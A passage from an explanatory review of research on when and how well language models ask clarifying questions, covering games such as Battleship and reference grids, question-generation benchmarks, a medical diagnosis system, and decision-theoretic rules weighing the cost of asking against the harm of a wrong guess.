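More recent models don't all follow this pattern. *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?* (Jung, Mun and colleagues, 2025) compared three model families before and after tuning. The tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Qwen3 asked for information or confirmation less than the untuned versions, but the tuned Llama 4 Maverick did so more. "Tuning" here covers every step that turns a raw model into a chatbot, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

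### Questions on Reddit

Jung and colleagues also compared how people and six models reply to posts on Reddit's r/NoStupidQuestions, where users ask about everyday matters. They collected 3,564 posts and 38,205 comments. They chose half of the posts because several people had replied with questions, so the sample overstates how often Reddit users do this.

Given only a post, some of the six models asked far fewer questions than people did. Others asked many, but most of these were rhetorical or requests for information. All six asked for confirmation or started a repair less often than people did. A prompt that invited questions "if necessary" made the models ask for information too often. In one case, the share of such requests was 85 percentage points above the human level.

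The models also tended to ask later in a reply. People usually asked for information in a short, separate comment, sometimes just "why". Models often asked inside or at the end of a long answer, for example by offering to say more about a related topic. A question placed there may help with the next message, but it comes too late to improve the current answer.

Reddit comments are a poor standard for judging when a chatbot should ask a question. A reader with no answer can scroll past, and dozens of others may reply, so nobody is responsible for finding out what the poster meant. People also use questions there to joke, object or show that they don't care. Jung and colleagues describe these habits without judging whether any question came at a useful moment.

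### Similar rates, different results

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, report that models were "three times less likely" than people to start a clarification. That figure compares people and models in different roles. In logs from two chatbot services, users clarified in 6% of their turns and the chatbots in 2% of theirs. But in a set of conversations where people played the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns.

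Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the chatbots, compared with 3% with the human assistants. The correction rate is better evidence of a problem than the rate of asking, because it measures misunderstandings that someone had to fix. But the human assistants handled a limited range of requests, while chatbot users can ask for anything, so not all of the extra corrections reflect missed chances to clarify.

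Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 opening messages to chatbots, such as "I need to remove a heart". A model passes if it asks when a forecasting program predicts that the user will otherwise have to continue or repair the conversation. Ordinary models asked the right kind of question on only 2% of the messages that called for a clarifying or follow-up question, and correctly didn't ask on 96% of the messages that needed none. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored about 25% overall, the same as GPT-4o, so reasoning didn't help here. The test judges timing by the forecaster's predictions rather than by when people ask, and the forecaster was only modestly better than chance on ordinary conversations. To reduce this problem, the team kept the messages that the forecaster had predicted correctly and with the most confidence.

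### Does a difference mean a mistake?

Models that ask at different moments from people may still be asking at the right ones. The difference would show bad timing only if people choose good moments for themselves and those moments are also good for a model. The CoDraw results cast doubt on both assumptions, since people reacted differently to the same kind of gap and their timing did little to help a model with different gaps.

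The Minecraft game shows another problem, which is that people can often act first without losing much time. Suppose a Builder has an 80% chance of reading an instruction correctly, and that asking and getting a reply takes ten seconds. If the Architect is watching and a wrong guess takes 20 seconds to fix, guessing loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 seconds on average, so the Builder should go ahead. If a mistake means two minutes of rebuilding, guessing loses 24 seconds on average, so asking is better, even though the Builder is equally unsure in both cases.

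A chatbot giving a one-line answer is much like a Builder placing one block, because the user can correct it immediately. A model that writes a long report, or works through a task while the user is away, may do a lot of work based on a wrong guess before anyone objects. In those cases, copying the Builders' habit of going ahead without asking would be a mistake, even though it would make the model more like people.

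People also ask after acting. More than half of the labelled questions in the Minecraft dialogues were confirmation questions, many of them checks on what the Builder had just done. A comparison that counts only questions asked before acting makes people look more careless than they are. A model that learned to go ahead as Builders do, but not to ask "like that?" afterwards, would have learned only part of their strategy.

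Asking at the same moments as people doesn't prove that a model's timing is good either. A model that started building after the instruction "the same thing on the other side" would have matched the human Builder exactly, and might have had to redo the same work. A better standard is whether a question was needed. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026), for example, compares the number of questions a model asks with the number needed to identify an object.

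### Do models ask about what they would get wrong?

Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, tested this using recordings of a game with colour grids. A speaker sees three grids of nine coloured squares and describes one, for instance "Bottom left is bright pink". A listener then has to pick out that grid. The game is harder when the grids have similar colours.

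Three models that accept images first had to choose a grid five times for each item, and the researchers took each model's most common choice as its answer. The models then saw the same items with an instruction to ask a question if they were uncertain. If a model asks at the right moments, its questions should fall on the items it got wrong when it had to choose. The table covers about 480 items.

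| Model | Asked: easy items | Asked: medium items | Asked: hard items | Accuracy when forced to choose: all items | Accuracy when forced to choose: items it later asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6% | 17% | 17% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26% | 23% | 24% | 77% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | No questions |

GPT-5-mini's timing was fairly good. It asked more on the harder items, and had been less accurate on the items it asked about. Based on these figures, it asked questions on roughly 40% of the items it would have got wrong and 10% of those it would have got right. By the formula used earlier for hedges, a question from GPT-5-mini multiplied the odds that it would have erred by about four, compared with 1.7 at best for hedges based on models' reported beliefs in the block puzzle. Even so, about seven in ten of its questions were on items it would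 have got right anyway.

GPT-5-mini's questions also revealed doubt that repeated sampling barely detected. Across its five attempts, it gave the same answer 99% of the time on average, and 96% of the time on the items it later asked about.

The larger Qwen model asked nearly twice as often, but its questions were unrelated to difficulty, and it had been about as accurate on the items it asked about as on the rest. Its timing was slightly better on the full set of recordings, where its accuracy was 63% on the items it asked about and 71% overall. The smaller Qwen model almost never asked, although it chose the wrong grid nearly half the time and had the same instruction to ask if uncertain.

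The human listeners got 94% of these items right. They could reply to the speaker, but Ali and colleagues report only their accuracy, so we can't tell whether people would have asked about the same items. The people also had an advantage because each pair played 60 rounds and could develop shared names for colours and patterns, while the models saw only the speaker's first description.

Asking at the right moment may not help a model if its question is poor. When a researcher answered the larger Qwen model's questions, the model's accuracy on those items fell slightly, from 78% to 74%.

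## Are models' questions as informative as people's?

Researchers often judge the quality of a question by its expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty that the answer will bring, measured in bits:

expected information gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

where H is entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that Testoni and Fernández used for their Drawer.

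Suppose a friend is thinking of one of 16 animals, all equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If eight of them have fur, "Does it have fur?" leaves eight animals, or 3 bits, whatever the answer, so the question provides 1 bit of information. "Is it the otter?" has a 1 in 16 chance of identifying the animal, but otherwise leaves 15 animals, or 3.91 bits. On average 3.66 bits remain, so this question provides only 0.34 bits. Halving the list each time takes four questions, compared with an average of 8.4 when naming one animal at a time.

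The same calculation works for clarifying questions. If there is a 60% chance that the speaker means the 1967 *Jungle Book*, asking "The 1967 film or the 2016 one?" gains 0.97 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for a question with two possible answers.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) prove in *Game of Thought* that halving the list is the best strategy in Twenty Questions if the player may ask any yes/no question and the list always divides evenly. It needs the fewest questions in the worst case, and also on average if every item is equally likely. Real possibilities are seldom equally likely, and some matter more than others. A question that checks only for a disease with a 1% chance gains just 0.08 bits of information, yet a doctor may be right to ask it first if the disease is deadly. Cui and colleagues therefore also consider a version of the game in which delay does more harm for some items than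 for others. The number of bits a question gains also isn't enough to determine whether it is worth asking at all.

### Battleship with questions

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) measured information gain in a cooperative version of Battleship. Four ships, each two to five squares long, lie hidden on an 8 × 8 board. One player, the Captain, tries to sink them in as few shots as possible. On each turn the Captain can shoot at a square or ask a question of the Spotter, who sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. The Captain gets at most 15 questions and 40 shots per game.

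The team recorded 42 people playing 126 games in pairs. They then had three language models each play 54 games as Captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The last row of the table gives results for a simple program that asks no questions and always shoots at the square most likely to contain a ship.

| Captain | Questions per game | Gain per question (bits) | Questions that gained nothing | Targeting score |
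|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 14.9 | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| Program that never asks | 0 | – | – | 0.614 |

The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both hitting ships and not wasting shots. Because Spotters make mistakes, Grand and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is wrong, which lowers the most information a question can provide from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

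GPT-5 gained about a third more information per question than people did, and it finished its games in fewer shots. Its average question was as informative as one with a 32% chance of a "yes", compared with 19% for people and 12% for Llama-4-Scout (converted from the published averages). Nearly a fifth of Llama-4-Scout's questions were about things that the board or earlier answers had already settled.

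People rarely wasted a question completely, but they often asked about small areas. One Captain's "one in the bottom left corner?" gained 0.12 bits, while another's "Is orange vert?" gained 0.52. Asking about small areas may be partly sensible. Grand and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer questions whose answers are easy to interpret, and after a "yes" about the corner, the Captain knows where to shoot next. Questions with a high gain can be awkward for a person to use. For example, GPT-4o asked whether any ship touched D1, D2, D3, E7 or H1, which gained 0.51 bits.

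The measure also assumes that the Spotter understands the question. One Captain asked, "Is red close to green?" The Spotter answered no, but all the researchers who labelled the question thought the answer was yes. They judged about 5% of the human questions vague and 4% ambiguous.

The players also differed in when they asked questions. People and GPT-5 asked several early and saved others for later, when they had learned from hits and misses what else they needed to know. Llama-4-Scout tended to use all 15 at the start. Human pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, though keener players may have both asked more and played better.

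The program that never asks did as well as the average person with eight questions, because it calculated where the ships were likely to be, while people mostly guessed. A good question is of limited use to a player who can't work out what the answer implies.

### How software picked better questions

Grand and colleagues then gave the models a program that chooses among their questions. It works as follows:

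1. The program generates many complete boards that fit everything revealed so far, and gives each one a weight for how likely it is.
2. The language model writes up to ten candidate yes/no questions.
3. A language model translates each question into a short piece of code that takes a board and returns yes or no.
4. The program runs the code on all the generated boards. The weighted share of boards that return "yes" is p, the chance that the true answer is yes.
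5. It computes each question's gain as H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1), which allows for the one answer in ten that is wrong, and asks the question with the highest gain.
6. After the reply, it multiplies the weight of each board by 0.9 if the board agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

For example, if three candidate questions have a 5%, 25% and 50% chance of a "yes", their gains are 0.12, 0.41 and 0.53 bits, so the program asks the third. It then gives 90% of the weight to the half of the boards that agree with the answer, and 10% to the other half in case the Spotter was wrong.

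The program also uses the weighted boards to decide where to shoot and whether to ask a question first. It shoots at the square that contains a ship on the largest weighted share of the boards. To decide whether to ask, it looks one turn ahead and multiplies the average chance of a hit after hearing the answer by 0.95. It asks if the result is greater than the chance of a hit now. For example, if the best square has a 40% chance and an answer would raise that to 60% on average, the program compares 57% with 40% and asks. If the best square is already at 90% and an answer would raise that to 93%, it compares 88% with 90% and shoots.

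With all of this in place, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%. It also beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons, at about 1% of the cost. Grand and colleagues compared separate games on the same board and counted whoever sank the ships in fewer shots as the winner. The table shows what each part contributed.

| What the program decided for Llama-4-Scout | Gain per question (bits) | Targeting score |
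|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.242 | 0.367 |
| Which question to ask | 0.469 | 0.393 |
| Where to shoot | 0.266 | 0.685 |
| Both | 0.479 | 0.741 |
| Both, and whether to ask or shoot | 0.490 | 0.764 |

Better questions almost doubled the information gained but hardly improved the score while the model still chose its own shots. Having a program choose the shots produced 80% of the total improvement by itself, even though the questions stayed about as poor as before. Much of that improvement didn't depend on answers, since the program scores 0.614 without asking any questions. With the program choosing the shots, the answers to Llama-4-Scout's own questions raised the score from 0.614 to 0.685, and better questions raised it to 0.741.

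The second row also shows that Llama-4-Scout could write good questions. The best of its ten candidates was as informative on average as the questions GPT-5 asked unaided, but Llama-4-Scout didn't pick it without the program. GPT-5 had much less to gain from the program, which raised the information gain of its questions from 0.470 to 0.499 bits but didn't improve its score.

The program also helped in *Guess Who?*, where a player had eight yes/no questions and one guess to identify one of 100 characters. Eight perfect questions can distinguish 256 characters. When the program chose both the questions and the final guess, Llama-4-Scout's success rate rose from 30% to 72%, and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%.

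These games are convenient because a program can generate everything that might be true. Nobody can list everything a user might want from "Write something for Anna's leaving party", and Grand and colleagues say that other settings would need a model of the possibilities learned from data.

### Working out what is missing

Outside such games, the asker often has to work out which fact is missing before composing a question about it. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, built a test of this called HotpotQA-FLM. They took trivia questions that need two or three facts from Wikipedia and deleted one of the facts. The tested model read the rest and wrote one question. A small model replied with whichever of about 40 sentences seemed to answer it best, and another copy of that small model tried the trivia question again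 with the sentence added. The score for the tested model's question is

recovery = (score with the reply − score without the fact) ÷ (score with the fact − score without it)

On 400 test items, the small model scored 53.0 without the missing fact and 71.7 with it. GPT-4o's questions raised the score to 61.6, recovering 46% of the gap, and questions written by a person raised it to 68.8, recovering 84%. According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4o's questions recovered 48% as much as the human questions did, but these results make it about 55%. Llama 3 8B's questions recovered 12% of the gap, less than the 30% recovered by repeating the trivia question word for word.

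One item asked for the years in office of the president under whom Roger Egeberg was an assistant secretary. The remaining text named Nixon as the president but didn't give his years in office. The person asked when Nixon was president. GPT-4o asked a well-worded question about which president Egeberg had served under, although the text already gave that information.

The human score probably overstates how well people in general would do, because one of the paper's three authors wrote all 400 questions and knew how the test worked. Restoring the deleted fact improved the answer on only 114 of the 400 items (28.5%), so the percentages are based on fewer cases than they seem to be. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence of how far current models trail people.

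*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses problems that each lack exactly one piece of information, which makes clear what counts as a good question. The model has to identify the question that would supply the missing piece. OpenAI's o1-preview did so for 98% of maths problems written as equations and 91% of those written in words, but for only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. GPT-4o scored 97% on the equations, 27% on logic and 24% on planning. The missing quantity in a short maths problem is usually easy to spot, but most of the unknown facts in a logic puzzle can't change the conclusion, so the model has to trace which ones still could.

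### Several gaps, and when to stop

Many requests lack more than one detail. The price of a train ticket, for example, may depend on the route, the date and the passenger's age, so one question isn't enough to determine it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, extended *QuestBench* to such cases with MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They call the number of missing details k, which is 3 in the ticket example. Their main measure, "final sufficiency", is whether the answers a model has collected are enough to determine the solution, even if the model then gets it wrong.

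The tested models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, called an incomplete logic problem complete only 0.6% of the time. But they underestimated how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

The models were also poor at identifying which facts they needed. When two were missing, no model picked exactly the right set on more than 40% of the logic problems, and when three were missing, none did so on more than 20%. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. They solved these problems correctly when Huang and colleagues supplied the missing facts, so the difficulty wasn't in the logic that came afterwards.

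Models did better when they could ask questions one at a time, getting each answer before asking the next, than when they had to ask the same number all at once. A bad first question made surprisingly little difference for 12 of 14 models. When their first question missed but the second was useful, their conversations reached sufficiency almost as often as when the first was useful, within five percentage points. On harder problems, the stronger models kept finding useful questions later in the conversation, while weaker ones often stopped too early and guessed.

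In the medical problems, the order of the questions also mattered, and models that asked everything necessary but in the wrong order got fewer diagnoses right. Huang and colleagues give the example of a 35-year-old with pain in the arm or hand. The model asks where the pain is worst, is told it is the hand, rules out fingers that change colour in the cold, and then asks whether a finger clicks or catches when it bends. The last question would make little sense if the pain were in the elbow.

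In the general-knowledge problems, the models played Twenty Questions and wrote their own questions. Their early questions narrowed the options quickly, but later ones often failed to separate the last few similar candidates. Models whose questions were about equally informative also differed considerably in how often they found the answer. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished set of questions and answers, the stronger models named the object more often. As in Battleship, the models failed in some cases because they didn't use the answers.

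MT-InfoSeek has no human scores, so it can't show whether people would also stop too early. Every missing fact in its problems also has an exact answer, which a real user may not have.

### Asking as a doctor's job

Diagnosis is unusual because asking questions is a large part of the work. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and revise their diagnosis as results come in.

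EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists working alone, and they would normally refer cases as hard as the journal's to specialists.

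The study shows that, on simulated cases, an AI system can be better than a generalist working alone at reaching a correct diagnosis through a long series of questions and tests. It is much weaker evidence that the system asks better questions than doctors do, because the score also depends on medical knowledge and on reasoning from the results. Looking things up raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points, so lack of knowledge accounted for some of their errors. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian news report on the study, adds that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel arrangement added some further improvement.

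This problem is worth taking seriously because Huang and colleagues report that in MediQ, an earlier test of medical questioning, a mid-sized model got roughly 60–70% of cases right from the opening information alone. The complex journal cases are presumably much harder to guess, but testing MAI-DxO on only their opening information would show how much its questions contributed. It would be even better to give physicians the evidence MAI-DxO had collected and see how many more cases they solved.

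The best evidence about how MAI-DxO chooses questions is the cost of its diagnoses. A version designed to save money still diagnosed 81% of the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with, so it evidently didn't need to order every test to find the answer. Real patients will be harder to question, since they forget things and describe symptoms vaguely. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system while physicians assess them independently.

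### Composing, choosing or starting

In Battleship, GPT-5 asked more informative questions than the average person. Even Llama-4-Scout usually had a good question among its ten candidates, so composing questions is not models' main weakness.

Models are weak at choosing what to ask about, and they get worse as more information is missing. GPT-4o's question about Egeberg and the failures on logic puzzles are both examples, and the puzzle failures occurred in models as recent as Gemini 3 Flash. Those models also tended to stop asking too soon. Weaker models also make poor use of the answers, which asking better questions won't fix.

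But all of these tests either told the model to ask or offered asking as an option. In ordinary conversation, models mostly don't ask. GPT-4o asked for clarification on only three of Su and Cardie's 575 ambiguous questions, so perfect clarifying questions would have improved at most three replies, while mediocre ones on half of the 575 could have improved many more. Models' largest weakness in conversation is therefore that they rarely start asking. Choosing good questions matters most once a model has started, particularly when it needs more than one answer.

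## When is a question worth its cost, and do models follow that rule?

A model may be right to ask for clarification only rarely, since many guesses are correct and every question takes up the user's time. We can tell when asking would have been better by putting numbers on the harm of a wrong guess and the burden of a question.

### A rule for asking

Suppose an assistant's best guess at what the user means is right with probability p. Acting on the right reading is worth 1 point to the user, and acting on a wrong one costs L points. A question costs c points in time and attention, and the user's reply settles the matter. On average, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L and asking earns 1 − c, so asking is better when

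(1 − p)(1 + L) > c

The left side is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the resulting loss, which is the missed point plus any harm done. The table applies the rule with c = 0.1, so each question subtracts a tenth of the value of a right answer.

| Chance the guess is right (p) | Harm if wrong (L) | Average loss from guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | Ask |
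| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | Answer |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 | Ask |

The assistant is equally sure in the last two rows, but a wrong guess does harm in only one of them. For instance, sending a contract to the wrong Anna might do far more harm than sending it to the right one does good. The assistant should ask whenever its confidence p is below 1 − c/(1 + L), which is 90% if L is 0 and 98% if L is 4. A fixed instruction such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" is right for only one level of harm.

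### Mistakes that a correction can undo

The assistant can also go ahead with a stated assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the user corrects it at a cost of r points and then gets the right answer. The average loss is (1 − p)r, so a stated assumption beats asking when

(1 − p)r < c

In the table's first row, if a correction subtracts 0.2 points, stating the assumption loses 0.04 points on average, while asking a question loses 0.1. Asking is better than guessing silently, but stating the assumption is better than both. If a correction subtracts fewer points than a question, stating the assumption is better than asking however unsure the assistant is, because the user needs to make a correction only some of the time.

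That holds only for mistakes the user can undo. "I meant the 2016 film" takes seconds to type, but a correction can't undo the mistake once the wrong Anna has read a contract. In that case, r equals the whole loss from a wrong guess. In the table's last row, r is then 5 points and the average loss is 0.25, so the assistant should ask first.

The user also has to notice the mistake. If users catch only half of the wrong assumptions in the first row, the average loss is 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.12, slightly more than the loss from asking. Stating an assumption on the third page of a report, where users can easily overlook it, may therefore be a poor substitute for asking a question.

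*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that estimates before each turn how well it would do by asking first and how well by acting and perhaps being corrected. When simulated users could easily correct its answers, it often estimated that asking would not help. On household planning tasks, where corrections weren't the focus, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to clarify, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

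### The value of information

The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Howard. In general,

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (best expected score after that answer) − (best expected score now)

and the question is worth asking if its value exceeds its cost. If there is a 60% chance that the speaker means the 1967 *Jungle Book*, guessing earns 0.6 on average and knowing the film earns 1, so the question is worth 0.4. Expected information gain can give a different verdict. Had the same actor voiced Kaa in both films, asking which film the speaker meant would still gain 0.97 bits, but it would be worth nothing because both replies lead to the same answer.

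*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) applied a version of this idea, the expected value of perfect information, to clarifying questions on technical forums. In its example, a user wants help configuring environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking about the make of the user's wifi card is a poor one, because the answer is unlikely to help. Asking whether the user has a specific version of Ubuntu on a specific type of processor is also poor, because a "no" reveals little.

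Their program scores each candidate question by averaging, over the likely answers, how useful the post would be with that answer added. The score doesn't subtract the usefulness of the post as it stands. Subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking, since the amount is the same for every candidate, but without it the score can't show whether any question is worth asking. Experts also disagreed about which of ten questions was best, with pairs agreeing only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.15), though they agreed much more on which questions were acceptable (0.58).

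Dong and colleagues had language models estimate how likely each possible user intention was, imagine the answers to several questions, and ask the best question if its value exceeded its cost. In one test, each question cost the same, but a correct guess was worth 1 point for an animal and 10 for a disease. They compared this method with simpler strategies, including confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method scored higher than the simpler strategies at the three lowest costs, most clearly at 0.05 points per question, where it scored 5.01 against 3.65. At a cost of 0.10, it scored lower, 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored zero, so it must have asked questions that weren't worth their cost. Overconfidence about how much the answers would help is a plausible cause, since the models' beliefs about diseases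 were less well calibrated than those about animals.

Real answers can also be unhelpful or wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task, for example by dropping an object, and may not know why. The right repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong one carries 11 in total, and a question carries 3. The person who replies names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. The robot should then ask if its own diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. If the person were always right, the threshold would be 70%. Changing the penalty for asking affects the threshold more. At 1 unit the threshold is 82%, at 6 it is 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

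### Which requests gain the most?

To apply any of these rules, a model needs to recognise which requests it would answer better after asking a question. Zhang and Choi (2025) test this ability in *Clarify When Necessary*. They divide clarification into three stages: deciding whether to ask, writing the question, and using the reply. To isolate the first stage, they supply ready-made questions and replies for the other two. The model must score each request to predict how much clarification will improve its answer.

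Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to when a model should ask, since clarification does little when a request has one obvious reading or the model lacks the facts. Zhang and Choi measured how much obvious readings matter by having GPT-3 answer AmbigQA questions with and without clarification. Clarification raised accuracy from 23% to 41% when every listed reading counted equally, but only from 52% to 62% when the readings reflected how annotators had originally understood the questions.

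How often a model should ask also depends on the user, since some people value speed and others value care. Zhang and Choi therefore give each method a budget, such as 30% of requests, and let it ask about those with the highest scores. This amounts to the same rule, because a larger budget corresponds to a lower c.

The paper's own scoring method, Intent-Sim, has the model write a clarifying question and simulate ten user replies. The more the replies differ in meaning, the higher the score. When GPT-3 could clarify only 30% of the questions, choosing them with Intent-Sim achieved 49% of the improvement from clarifying every question, compared with 30% for choosing at random. A simpler method that sampled different answers to the original question did just as well. Across six combinations of model and task, Intent-Sim's AUC for identifying the requests that clarification would improve was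 only between 0.50 and 0.63. The models date from 2023 or earlier, but the task is clearly difficult, and a correct rule for when to ask is of little use if the estimates of p are poor.

### Several agents, one person

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the person could be doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that work for one person, each missing one detail. In each period, an agent can search old records for the detail or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also submit a question. The person is only sometimes available and answers at most one question at a time.

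Having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. Suppose the person is available half the time and the records have a 50% chance of containing the detail the agent needs. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, but an agent with one other task should ask immediately, because it can do that task while waiting for the reply. This raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw a question once they have found the answer can have a similar effect. In the same example, it adds as much to the person's workload but slightly lowers the total cost, from 3.60 to 3.55. Asking less therefore doesn't always make better use of the person's time.

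An agent also can't work out on its own how urgent its question is. Suppose task A is urgent and its missing detail is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its detail probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A's question first. Now add task C, which is the least urgent but which only the person can resolve. The person should then answer B's question first and let A's agent search the records, because that agent will probably find the detail and leave the person free for C.

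Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other when both need the same person, and counts that delay as part of the cost of asking. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its costs averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible and were 18–31% lower than those of three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol agents that chose suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the policy saved an average of 11% compared with one that ignored the delays, though the saving varied greatly across the ten cases.

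However, the model leaves out the important option of stating an assumption and carrying on, because its agents never act on a guess. For details that are easy to change later, that option would often be better than waiting for anybody.

### Early or late

During a long task, the loss from a wrong guess (r in the rule) grows with every step that depends on that guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing a detail from each of 84 task descriptions and supplying it partway through, in more than 6,000 runs across four models. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results show how useful the information was at each point, regardless of whether a model would have requested it.

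The table shows results for two kinds of missing detail, the goal (what the agent should produce) and the input (which data it should use). Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and missing detail | Never missing | Supplied at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
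| Short tool tasks, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Coding tasks, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Coding tasks, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the short tool tasks, learning the goal at the 10% mark (the first or second action) helped nearly as much as knowing it from the start, but by the 30% mark about three quarters of the benefit was gone. Learning the input helped less at first, but its benefit faded more gradually, perhaps because agents can discover some of the input by exploring.

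In the coding tasks, agents did better with the missing detail than without it, even when they got it 90% of the way through. This contradicts the abstract by Gulati and colleagues, which says that clarification after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than none. On a third set of tasks, set in a simulated company, learning the goal made no clear difference at any point, though agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions. The evidence for the steep drop for goals therefore comes from one set of short tasks and 18 combinations of model and task. Asking early about the goal is still sensible, because on the evidence so far it is never much worse and is sometimes far better.

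The team also let agents ask questions in 300 sessions of the company tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 50% of the way through. Every task lacked a detail, so how late GPT-5.2 asked is better evidence of a problem than how often it asked, though Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier".

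### Do models follow the rule?

A study by You and colleagues directly tested whether models weigh the costs of getting help. The researchers gave 2,291 multiple-choice exam questions to seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each question, the model could choose one of four answers or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert, but consulting incurred a fixed fee and a waiting cost. The prompt stated all the terms, including the expert's accuracy. The researchers tested 54 combinations of accuracy and cost.

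The rule here is to consult the expert if

own confidence < expert's accuracy − fee − waiting cost

If an expert is right 80% of the time, and consulting them carries a fee of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.1 for waiting, a model should consult the expert when it is less than 60% confident in its own answer. You et al. measured each model's confidence with a separate prompt and calibrated it on other questions.

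At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model should always answer by itself, however unsure it is. Even a correct answer from the expert leaves it with at most −0.5 points, while its own answer earns 0 or 1. All seven models still consulted the expert, in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

| Terms of the offer | Consulting, according to the rule | Consulting, as observed |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | Falls by 10.1 to 15.6 points | Between a fall of 0.6 and a rise of 14.4 points |
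| Free expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% | Rises by 42.0 to 72.4 points | Between a fall of 4.3 and a rise of 5.6 points |
| Waiting cost is 1.5 | 0% of trials | 20.8% to 94.1% of trials |

Six of the seven models consulted more often at the highest waiting cost than when there was none. The models responded to their own doubt, but the terms of the offer, which determine how much doubt justifies consulting, had little effect or shifted their behavior in the wrong direction.

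The test's design limits how far this result generalizes. You et al. chose only models that consulted a free expert on between 5% and 95% of questions, and they turned off the models' reasoning, so each model answered with a single digit. A wider experiment with 46 models from nine developers, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave more varied results. At the highest waiting cost, where consulting guaranteed a loss, 28 of the models clearly consulted on more than 5% of questions, and 16 on more than half.

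### Where the decision goes wrong

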